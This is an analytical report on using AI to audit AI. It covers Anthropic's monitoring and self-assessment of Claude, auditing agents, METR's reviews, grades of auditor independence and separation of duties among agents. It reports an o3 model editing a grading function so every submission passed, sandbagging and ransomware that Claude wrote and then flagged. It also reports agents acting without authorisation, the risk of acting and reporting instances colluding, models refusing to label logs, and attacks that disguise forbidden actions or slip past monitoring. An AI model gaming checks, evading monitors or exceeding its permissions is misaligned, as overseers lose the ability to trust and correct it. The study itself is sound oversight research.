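A gap in Anthropic's own safeguards shows how much text an audit can involve. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. At a minute per exchange, one person would need more than 1,100 years of full-time work to read them all.

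Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They mostly read transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so their review doesn't measure how many harmful ones it missed. But without a model, Anthropic could only have read a sample. If 62 exchanges had been harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of including any of them.

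Models also do most of the routine reading inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scan much of what employees' agents do, and a second stage discards likely false alarms and summarises the rest. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work on a task) a week. Opus 4.8 also reviews proposed code changes. Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of the company's code review, although WinBuzzer reported that engineers still review changes before merging them.

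Anthropic plans to have "eyes on everything" by the time AI doubles the pace of its research. It would log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also proposed publishing a measure of how well it oversees its agents' actions, and it expects embedded outside evaluators to monitor that measure.

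Outsiders have no more time to read transcripts than insiders do. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine after the Hugging Face incident and gave most of the analysis to agents.

### What the builder already knows

The agent that wrote the pathogen filter knows which search terms it considered and rejected, which pages it found hard to classify, and which shortcut it took to finish by Friday. An outside auditor could work out some of this from the code, but rejected ideas may not appear there. The developer can ask the agent where the filter is most likely to fail and test those places first. This takes little time and may save days if the agent is right.

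The value of the builder's answer depends on what the builder notices and is willing to disclose. Anthropic's staff know of some simple ways to disable the company's monitoring of its agents. They asked Mythos 5, several earlier models and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, and Mowshowitz reports that none mentioned these methods. This is some reassurance that models won't sabotage the monitoring, but it is discouraging for the prospect of using them to audit it. The models were only guessing, and might do better if they could read the monitoring code. A METR staff member who tried to get past the monitoring found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, though none were as severe as those it already knew about.

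### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude check its own conversations with customers for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. After Claude answers a user's message as usual, the system adds a short instruction that the user does not see, along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation.

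The hidden exchange does not become part of the later conversation. Every night the system groups the day's flags by customer and refers customers with several serious flags to an enforcement team, according to AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese report on the technique.

Self-assessment takes little computing power because Claude has just processed the conversation and still holds the intermediate calculations in a store called the KV cache. A separate classifier, a model that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, must process the conversation and the safety rules from scratch. AI寒武纪 reports that some classifiers take up nearly a quarter of a system's computing power. Self-assessment adds less than 2%, since Claude needs to produce only about ten more tokens, or a few words.

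A second Chinese report, 新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), describes one of Anthropic's examples. A user who claimed to be running a security exercise asked Claude for a program to encrypt folders, then asked for it to delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. Claude wrote the program. In the hidden assessment immediately afterwards, Claude classed the conversation as a ransomware violation, recorded that it had not refused and gave the conversation the highest priority score, 10. In another example, Claude refused the request but still reported it, with a score of 5.

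Claude could block such conversations immediately, but Anthropic found that this worked poorly. In a test with 24 prohibited tasks, blocking cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked user learns which request caused the problem and can rephrase it. When Claude reported silently, it flagged 21 of the 24 attempts. However, a user may already have the ransomware when the enforcement team reads the report.

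Anthropic taught Claude to write these assessments in two stages. In the first, it gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's safety rules and had it assess invented conversations. Some of these conversations broke the rules and others only seemed to, such as one with a student's exam question about security flaws. Claude then learned to imitate the assessments. In many of the conversations, Claude had gone along with a harmful request, so Anthropic trained it only on the assessment at the end to avoid teaching it to comply.

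In the second stage, Anthropic rewarded Claude for assessments in the right format that correctly identified violations, their category and subcategory, and whether Claude had refused. It also rewarded priority scores close to the teacher's.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. 新智元 reports that, at the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models that Anthropic compared caught about 16% of violations, the next two 44% and 53%, and the largest 96%. The technique also worked on kinds of misuse that Anthropic had left out of the training. For instance, when the researchers removed all examples of fraud, Claude still caught more than 80% of it.

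The best support for the argument from ability comes from *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful models can find subtler problems. A fixed classifier does not improve after its developers finish it, whereas a model that assesses its own conversations applies its latest abilities.

### When the yardstick is also a model

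The 78% figure measures agreement with another model. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment catches 78% of those 800, or 624. Its true catch rate is 82% if it also catches all 200 that the classifier missed, and 62% if it catches none of them. The comparison alone can't narrow this range.

The lower end is more likely if the two models miss things for the same reasons. Claude learned its judgments from Mythos Preview, and AI寒武纪 points out that a student model will not detect what its teacher could not. A reference classifier from the same family could miss the same things, and the test would then score the shared mistake as correct. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because some conversations counted as false alarms may be real misuse that only self-assessment detected.

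Anthropic still had good reason to make the comparison. A company that wants to replace an expensive check with a cheap one needs to know how much worse the cheap one performs, and people could not label enough ordinary traffic to find the rare violations in it. Outside the comparison, more than half of the offending organisations that self-assessment found had set off no other alarm in the previous month. In one case it found that a single customer had committed over 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led the company to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance scams. These cases show that the technique finds misuse that other safeguards miss, but not how much misuse all the safeguards miss together.

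About a third of the flags concerned behaviour that Anthropic's existing rules didn't cover. Claude may have found new kinds of harm in some of these cases and flagged things nobody had forbidden in others.

### Judging users and judging one's own engineering

A model that catches a user's misuse may still miss its own mistakes. In the ransomware example, Claude knew what ransomware was even while writing some, so one question was enough to make it apply that knowledge. But asking the agent that built the pathogen filter to reflect on its work will not teach it a slang term it never learned.

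Anthropic could also train Claude on thousands of conversations labeled with the right verdict, because it has written rules about misuse. Training an agent the same way to judge its own filters and test programs would require someone to know which of them were faulty. Developers can plant faults and reward an agent for finding them, but planted faults may differ from the agent's own mistakes.

The user is mostly responsible for the misuse. Claude has its own wrongdoing to admit only when it complied, and Anthropic rewarded it for admitting that accurately. But the company's researchers acknowledged, according to 新智元, that a model may judge its own recent actions leniently, a tendency related to the self-attribution bias that other researchers have measured. They also warned that the Claude that acts and the Claude that reports could collude, since both use the same weights and the same cached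 conversation.

In a small number of cases, Claude, working as an agent, did something the user had not authorised and then reported it. These cases are the closest self-assessment has come to an audit of an agent's own work. They support the permissive view, because the agent reported its misbehaviour in the same context in which it occurred. But nobody can calculate a catch rate from them without knowing how many unauthorised actions went unreported. An agent that knows it exceeded its instructions also has less to discover than one that wrongly believes its filter works.

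For the same reason, the rise from 16% to 96% may not carry over to engineering. When a developer moves to a larger model, users' requests do not become harder to recognise. But if the same model builds a system and checks it, a larger model will be better at both. It will make fewer mistakes, though those that remain will tend to be the ones it finds hardest to detect.

The wording of the instruction also affects Claude's verdict. If an administrator adds a note that a particular security test is authorised, Claude will pass requests within the test's scope and continue to flag others. This helps honest security testers, but it also gives whoever writes the instruction some control over the verdict.

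### Auditing agents in 2025 and since

Anthropic had tried something closer to a full audit a year earlier. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that look for unwanted goals and behaviour in language models. To test the agents, the researchers trained faults into models, so they knew in advance what the agents should find.

The first agent, an investigator, had to find a hidden goal in a model trained to keep that goal secret. Anthropic had earlier set the same challenge for teams of human researchers. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that show some of its internal activity. A single investigator succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with its first idea. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

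Another agent took a description of a behaviour, such as excessive flattery, then designed a test for it, wrote the code, ran it and analysed the results. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the implanted behaviour from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of exploratory conversations with a model. It uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

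An agent's reliability is easier to measure than a human auditor's, at least on faults the developer already knows about. A researcher who has learned a model's hidden goal cannot repeat the audit without that knowledge, but a developer can start an agent from the same point a hundred times and measure whether a new tool helps.

Anthropic pointed out that it had used the hidden-goal game both to develop the investigator and to test it, which may have inflated the result, and that implanted faults may not resemble natural ones. A reader commented that the missed behaviours included research sandbagging, where a model deliberately does poor research, and hardcoded test cases, where it writes a program that returns the answers a test expects. Three misses are too few to establish a pattern, but these two are among the faults that an auditor of an agent's engineering would most want to find.

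These percentages are for models more than a year old, and Anthropic has since moved on to other tools. By November 2025 it was using automated behavioural audits and Petri, an open-source auditing tool, to compare models. According to *protecting well being of users*, a summary of the company's methods, its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 in the audits for flattery and for encouraging users' delusions. In a different test, based on real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time. The two tests measure different things, so both results can be right, but a reader who saw only the automated audit would have thought better of the model. Anthropic still relies on automated behavioural audits in its 2026 system cards.

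### Newer models against human labels

Hall and Thompson made the comparison with human judgment that self-assessment lacked. They used MALT, a collection of logs from AI agents working on METR's test tasks. In October 2025, METR had people label some of these logs for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave the logs to the two OpenAI models METR had originally tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and to three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

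At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (exploiting the scoring method to get a high score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

In one of the easier cases, o3, an older OpenAI model, had to build a system for solving programming problems. It found that it shared a software library with the grading program, and edited the scoring function so that every submission passed. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept anything. Every auditor recognised this as reward hacking.

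An agent that states so clearly what it is doing is easy to audit. The sandbagging cases were also somewhat artificial, because researchers had typically told a model to underperform and then removed mentions of that instruction from its reasoning. A model that underperformed without being told to might leave different or fewer traces.

Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. They suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. The refusals count against the expectation that auditing will improve automatically with each new model, since two of Anthropic's newer models did none. The study was meant to test whether models can spot misbehaviour in general, and the two researchers have only begun to study whether models are as good at spotting it in models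 from their own developer.

### How many false alarms to expect

An 80% catch rate with 5% false positives sounds good, but what it means in practice depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent logs and 1% of them, or 100, contain misbehaviour. The auditor catches 80 of those and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless logs:

0.05 × 9,900 = 495.

People then have to read 575 flagged logs, of which only about one in seven contains a real problem. That proportion falls if misbehaviour is rarer. With a single bad log in 10,000, the auditor would raise about 500 false alarms and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the bad one.

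This is good enough for some purposes. Reading 575 logs is much less work than reading 10,000, and a company that would otherwise have read 50 at random will find far more misbehaviour this way. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 trajectories a week, so the 575 would take them eleven and a half weeks.

A company can save that time by filtering the flags again, but it will lose some of the real cases. Anthropic's internal monitoring does this, and Mowshowitz reports that its second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the real problems in two of the company's tests. Grouping flags by customer, as Anthropic does for self-assessment, loses fewer real cases, because a customer who misuses Claude every day gives it many chances to detect the misuse. Grouping helps less with an agent that inserts one backdoor, a hidden way into a system, and otherwise behaves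 well.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, and that the models they tested are unsuitable where nearly every case must be caught. Even the estimate needs some care. In the example the auditor flags 5.75% of all logs, and most of that is false alarms. A company that knows both error rates can subtract the false alarms and recover the true figure:

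(5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1%.

If the false-positive rate on the company's own logs is actually 5.5%, the same calculation gives a misbehaviour rate of about 0.3%. An error of half a percentage point would have made misbehaviour look three times as common as it is. People therefore need to label a random sample of the company's logs, including ones the auditor passed, before anyone relies on the estimate. Comparisons are safer. If the share of flagged logs jumps from 6% to 10% after an update to a coding agent, somebody should find out why, even if neither figure is exact.

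A developer could reasonably use such an auditor to decide which logs people should read first, or whether one version of an agent cheats more than another. The developer could not use a clean result to certify that no agent had tampered with a training run, and should not discipline an employee or close an account based on a single flag.

### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic went beyond log-reading in August, when it asked Claude to review its own account of the risk from Claude. The result is in Section 2.20 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), after about 55 pages arguing that current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own.

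The reviewer was an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the section assesses. Anthropic gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by declaring its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models."

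Claude judged the section candid and largely faithful to the record, but made three criticisms, which The Next Web described. It said that one part of the argument was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also said that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into that data. A model that has seen a test in training may do well on it without being any safer, and the section relied partly on such tests. Finally, Claude objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have removed only the sensitive details.

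Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the review with its report. It wrote that, with more time, the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail.

This is probably the best example so far of what the permissive rule could achieve. Claude searched material that the company would not show the public, and its findings were unwelcome and specific enough for staff to check. A complaint like that is useful whoever makes it, because others can check the record to see whether the data leaked. Claude's approval of the rest of the section is worth much less, because anyone who wanted to confirm that nothing important was missing would have to repeat the search.

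In 24 minutes, a model can read 55 pages many times, but it can only sample a large company's messages, documents and code. Anthropic chose the reviewer, the question and the time allowed. It asked whether the draft matched what the company knew, and a draft could pass that test even if the company was wrong about the risk. The public cannot judge the objection to the redaction because the incident is still redacted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of these reports but had not done so.

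### What METR found from outside

METR reviewed the same section in October with much less evidence than the company's own model had been given. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. Its feedback led to small changes but did not change METR's conclusions. METR agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced the wider access it now offers evaluators.

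METR's earlier review of the February 2026 Risk Report is a better example of what outsiders can contribute. It covered the section on automated research and development, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected mainly to a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

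METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Readers who checked only whether METR accepted Anthropic's verdict would have missed most of what METR found.

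METR also had some confidential material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR could draw on from a previous review of another Anthropic report, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR depended on Anthropic to supply this material, whereas Claude could search the company's files itself.

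The two reviews covered different sections of different reports, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of reviewer is better. They suggest that instructions matter as much as access. An agent with the survey data could have found the miscounted answer in seconds if someone had asked it to check the figures. But a question like the one Anthropic put to Claude in August would not have exposed the gap in the argument about faster research.

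## The case for measuring independence by degrees

METR's staff took no cash from Anthropic for their October study of its research, but they worked from Anthropic's data and probably used Claude to analyse part of it. Calling the study "independent" would hide those ties from readers deciding how far to rely on it. Some researchers therefore propose splitting independence into parts and grading each one.

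### Older scales of independence

Engineers have graded the independence of software checks for decades. In the early 1990s, a committee examined how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, the National Academies' account of that review, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Checkers have technical independence if they took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. They have managerial independence if they decide what to test and when, and financial independence if the developers cannot cut their budget.

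The committee described four common arrangements. In "classical" checking, the checkers have all three kinds of independence. The US Navy did this for its Trident submarines by having one laboratory write the software and another check it. "Modified" checking puts two separate companies under one managing organisation, and "internal" checking uses a separate team inside the company that develops the software. In "embedded" checking, the checkers work beside the developers and report to the same managers. The committee considered this arrangement barely independent.

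Distance also had a drawback. The Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further a checking team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. Separate teams could also still share tools, such as the compiler that turns source code into a runnable program. The committee wanted checkers to test any shared tool separately, because a fault in it could hide errors from both teams. Two agents that run on the same model have a similar problem, but nobody can test a model as thoroughly as a compiler.

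Safety standards also tie the degree of independence to the danger. IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety systems, calls for an independent person, then an independent department, then an independent organisation as the required safety level rises, according to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*. The car industry's ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. That rating determines how independent the checks must be, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains.

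### Three scales for AI audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander give the fullest version of this idea for AI agents. They grade the independence of every audit from 0 to 3 on three axes. The principal axis covers who controls and pays the auditor, the substrate axis covers the components the auditor shares with the system it audits, and the evidence axis covers who could have altered the records unnoticed.

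| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the audited system share | Who could falsify the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with different versions of the model | The companies that operate or host the agent, since they control the logs |
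| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a rented cloud, with a different model family, developer and tools | The model's provider, by inventing a record before anyone seals it |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component; the auditor adds fixed rule-based tests and obtains data by its own route | Only someone who breaks into the secure hardware |

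Real arrangements can fall between two grades. Anthropic invited METR but did not pay it in cash, which puts their arrangement above grade 2. It falls short of grade 3, which requires enforceable access, because Anthropic can end the arrangement.

The substrate axis covers more than the model. Two agents from different developers may reach the company's files through the same connecting software, and a fault in that software would mislead both. A person who repeats a check by hand shares none of the listed components with the agents, although people and models may still find the same cases difficult.

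On the evidence axis, the step from grade 1 to grade 2 depends on tamper-evident records. A program computes a short fingerprint from each record, and an outside party keeps a copy of the fingerprints. Changing even one character of a record changes its fingerprint, so anyone can detect a later edit by recomputing the fingerprint and comparing it with the outside copy. This method cannot reveal that a record was false from the start. To address that problem, grade 3 requires secure hardware that signs a statement identifying the program that produced the record. The statement proves only which program ran, and that program may still have a fault.

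### Taking the lowest grade

Ghanem and Al-Bander summarise the three numbers by taking the lowest:

overall grade = min(principal, substrate, evidence).

They argue that someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to compromise independence on only one axis. An auditor under the developer's control can be made to sign any opinion, an auditor running the same model tends to miss what the builder missed, and forged records can support any conclusion. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the audited company's model to review the agent's own account of its work, the grades are (3, 0, 0) and the overall grade is 0. Averaging the grades would give the audit a 1 and conceal the problem.

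Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the lowest-grade rule with four others across all 64 combinations of grades, using a probability model with assumed values. Relative to the model, averaging the three grades overstated an audit's protection in 92% of combinations, taking the lowest grade in 27%, and multiplying the grades in 16%. Multiplying also ranked the audits slightly more accurately than taking the lowest grade, but it understated their protection more often. They kept the lowest-grade rule partly because it is easy to read and shows which axis is weakest. The comparison is a good argument against averaging, but it hardly settles the choice among the more pessimistic rules.

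Their argument also assumes someone is trying to cheat. A developer who trusts its staff and only wants to know whether the pathogen filter misses slang would gain more from having a different model do the audit than from sealed logs. Under the lowest-grade rule, that audit would still get a 0 if the evidence came from the agent's own account, however good the rest was.

### The protocol and its three rules

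Ghanem and Al-Bander set out seven steps for the auditor to follow:

1. List the agents involved, with their tools and permissions.
2. Map who pays, hosts and can instruct each party.
3. Record which models, tools and safeguards each side is running.
4. Collect the evidence and grade every record.
5. Probe the system's behaviour using a model or tools that differ from its own.
6. Have a person reach the opinion.
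7. Publish the opinion with all three grades.

The whole audit receives the evidence grade of the weakest record its opinion depends on. A developer therefore cannot raise the grade by adding many well-protected records that prove nothing important.

The disclosure rule, one of the three most important, caps an audit's score on the substrate axis at 1 if either side withholds what it is running. Each side must disclose the settings in force during the audit as well as product names. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safeguards that had silently loaded only part of its rules, so users who relied on its name and version would have been wrong about what was running. Gray Swan's mislabelled test runs were a similar mistake.

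The scope rule requires every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what was left out. A company that verifies records fingerprinted pages at 3,413 public web addresses, but had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. An outside witness can seal a genuine fingerprint of half a page, but it is evidence about only that half. In the constructed example, the record "490 of 500 dangerous pages caught" would have to include the fact that the agent found all 500 with the filter's own search terms. A reader might then see why the 98% catch rate could not be trusted.

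Finally, a named person with the authority to refuse must sign the opinion. AI systems may gather evidence and suggest explanations at any grade, but may not issue the opinion.

### Grading the pathogen filter

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the scales with an agent that matches a company's invoices to its orders, and their three set-ups also apply to the filter. In the simplest, the agent that wrote the filter also attests that it works. In the second, an internal team has another agent on the same model repeat the test, using ordinary logs. In the most separate, an outside firm uses another developer's model, a fixed rule-based test and tamper-evident records.

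The filter is not a language model, so the substrate grade has to be based on comparing the auditor with the agent that wrote the filter. Ghanem and Al-Bander do the same when they give a 0 to a model that audits invoices drafted by a model in its own family.

| Fault | Builder attests its own work (0, 0, 0) | Internal team, same model, ordinary logs (1, 0, 1) | Outside firm, other model, fixed test, sealed records (2, 3, 2) |
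|---|---|---|---|
| The builder never learned a slang term for a pathogen | Missed | Probably missed | May be caught |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks the model into grading it harmless | Missed | Probably missed | More likely to be caught |
| A bug lets through an exact copy of a known dangerous page | Caught if the builder notices | Caught if either agent notices | Caught by the fixed test |
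| An employee deletes failed runs from the log | Undetectable | Undetectable | Detectable |
| The builder and auditor agents agree to hide a fault | No second agent | Undetectable | Intended channels between them removed |

The internal team's set-up gets an overall grade of 0, the same as relying only on the builder's own report. This grade is harsh, because a fresh agent will catch some slips and the builder can no longer edit the log. But paying for a second team has added little protection against the slang term, because both agents learned the same vocabulary. Sending a biologist a random sample of the pages that the filter let through would be a cheap improvement, because the auditor for that check would share no component with the builder.

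The outside firm's audit gets a 2. Secure hardware would raise its evidence grade to 3, as in Ghanem and Al-Bander's own version, but the overall grade would stay at 2 because the developer still pays the firm. The firm's fixed test might compare the filtered data with an agreed list of dangerous pages and would find any exact copy. It would miss pages that are not on the list, so for these the firm depends on the other developer's model, which could fail to recognize the same slang.

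The firm also has to collect its own test pages, because the builder's 500 are flawed no matter who grades them. Grade 3 on the substrate axis requires this separate data collection, which an auditor in a hurry could easily overlook.

### Separating duties among agents

Grades describe an audit that somebody has already arranged. Engineers can also build separation of duties into the software that agents run on, so that a builder agent cannot approve or alter a test. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built such a system and measured how well it worked.

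A planner proposes an action, such as running a program or deleting a file. A policy gate, a fixed program with 17 rules and no language model, allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor later reviews the log. The agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the log. In the filter example, the builder could ask to run a test but could not approve its own request.

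Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases, including 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden action. With no controls, 98.3% of these attempts succeeded. A simple gate that inspected the text of commands cut the success rate to 43.6%, and the full set of roles cut it to 30.8%. Adding the operating system's sandbox, which limits where programs can write, cut it to 7.7%. So a good part of the protection came from an ordinary computer security measure rather than the division of roles.

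Instructions alone did far worse. When Jing prompted three models to require approval before anything dangerous, 94.7% of the disguised attempts got through. The figure is somewhat unfair to the models because Jing counted a request for human approval as a success for the attacker, assuming that no person was present and the agent would answer the request itself. He applied the same assumption to his own system.

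The full system also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate had refused none of the 54, but the sandbox allowed writing in fewer places than the gate did. The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant commands on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, a similar rate, but the simulation had predicted none of those five. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area because the file was on a different drive.

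Some of the faults Jing found matter for audits. An early version approved a description of an action without checking the file, so an agent could obtain approval, swap the file and run something else. Jing tied each approval to a fingerprint of the exact file, and the share of such tampering that the system blocked rose from 61% to 90%. Another version let an agent reuse an approval. The log also lost about 10% of records when two processes wrote to it at once and about 31% when eight did. A lock stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Sealing the log would not have exposed the losses, because the missing records never entered it. Jing found all four of the defects he reports by running attacks, not by reviewing the design.

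*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents that extend themselves, applies a similar division to building programs. One agent builds a program but cannot run it, and another runs it but cannot change it. The second agent receives the program with a fingerprint that identifies the exact version. An agent can pass permissions to the agents it starts but can never grant any to itself. This ban applies everywhere in L3M, but the split between builder and runner is a pattern developers may ignore.

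### When agents approve one another's requests

Separate roles help little if one agent can reach another that has the permission it lacks. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a payment in which one agent may draft the instruction, another may check its format and a third may submit whatever has passed the check. Each permission looks modest, but together the agents can pay out money that nobody authorised. Agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other", which a person cannot do. Kovrr, which sells software for governing AI, recommends giving agents that propose and agents that approve different classes of identity, with no chain of delegation from one class to the other. Jing's experiments did not cover agents that work together against the controls.

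Developers can at least measure how much separation a system has. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing et al., 2026) lists 599 outcomes that require some authority, such as deleting a file outside the project, and identifies the smallest group of participants who could bring about each one. In the two approval modes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 597 of the outcomes were possible, and 279 of those needed a second participant, either the user or an AI reviewer. In Full Access mode, the agent could bring about all 599 alone. That mode made only two more outcomes possible, but it removed the need for a second participant in the other 279.

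A setting's name can be a poor guide to what an agent can do alone. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing. But the agent can still change files by typing commands, and Chen and colleagues found that in planning mode it could achieve alone the same 537 outcomes as in building mode. Adding agents also did not necessarily add a check. In Codex and OpenCode, the helpers an agent started mostly had the same powers as the agent itself, so they increased the number of participants able to act alone.

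This measure covers only permissions. Codex scores the same whether the second participant is a person or an AI reviewer. A reviewer running on the same model as the agent would count as fully separate, though it could still score 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's substrate axis. A developer needs both measurements to judge whether an approval is meaningful.

### Objections to grading

Taking the lowest of three grades makes sense only if a 2 means roughly the same on every axis. Nobody has shown that it does, and Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that splitting or merging a level on one axis would change overall grades even if the audits stayed the same. This also affects the minimum grades they suggest: 1 on every axis for low-risk systems, 2 on every axis for high-risk ones, and (3, 2, 3) where safety is critical. In their probability model, an internal team with different technology and the best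 evidence, graded (1, 3, 3), outperformed an audit that just met the high-risk minimum, so a regulator enforcing that minimum would have rejected the better audit. They call the minimums placeholders and want auditors to publish all three grades. For now, publishing the grades seems more useful than setting minimums.

The substrate grade also depends on information that developers may not give. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI developers on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two years are not directly comparable because the index had added new questions and companies. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. If an auditor treated all undisclosed training data as shared, hardly any pair of commercial models could score above 1. But the protocol asks for data used to shape a model's behaviour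 only "where disclosed", so an auditor might award a 2 to models from different developers without knowing that one had been trained on the other's output.

Brundage and colleagues take a simpler approach, setting a threshold below which they do not call an auditor independent and adding safeguards against conflicts of interest above it. Because experts are scarce, they would let an auditor depart from the usual safeguards if it justified and prominently disclosed the departures. A threshold is easier to enforce than a scale and harder to misread, since a company cannot advertise "grade 1 independence" to customers who have never seen the scale. But customers would not learn from it that the auditor ran the same model as the builder, unless the threshold covered that too. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a threshold for who controls the auditor and requiring disclosure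 of other facts that affect its independence.

The grades have had almost no practical test. In the one outside application that Ghanem and Al-Bander report, the verification company that had found the half-read pages graded its own records, which is a self-review. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose an experiment in which researchers would plant faults in agents and have auditors at each substrate grade look for them, to see whether auditors at higher grades catch more. Their model also leaves out the harm done by false alarms, so it always favours more auditing, even when staff have to spend weeks investigating faults that do not exist.

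Even perfect grades would not show whether the auditor had asked a useful question. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance". For example, a regulator could appoint an outside firm to confirm, with sealed records and a different model, that the pathogen filter removes every page on an agreed list. The developer's model might still be able to help someone grow the pathogen, because it learned how from harmless-looking textbooks that nobody had thought to list.

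## Whether models judge their own work too leniently

Ghanem and Al-Bander give the lowest substrate grade both to an agent that reviews its own work in the original conversation and to a fresh copy of the same model. Experiments suggest that these two reviewers differ a good deal. A model may be lenient because a text reads like its own writing or because the conversation shows that it just wrote it, and a fresh conversation removes only the second cause.

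### Judges that favour their own writing

Researchers noticed the problem when they began using language models as judges, in place of human readers, to score or compare other models' answers. Some judges rate their own answers above comparable ones, a tendency called self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated whether judges do this because they recognise their own writing. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which the model had written.

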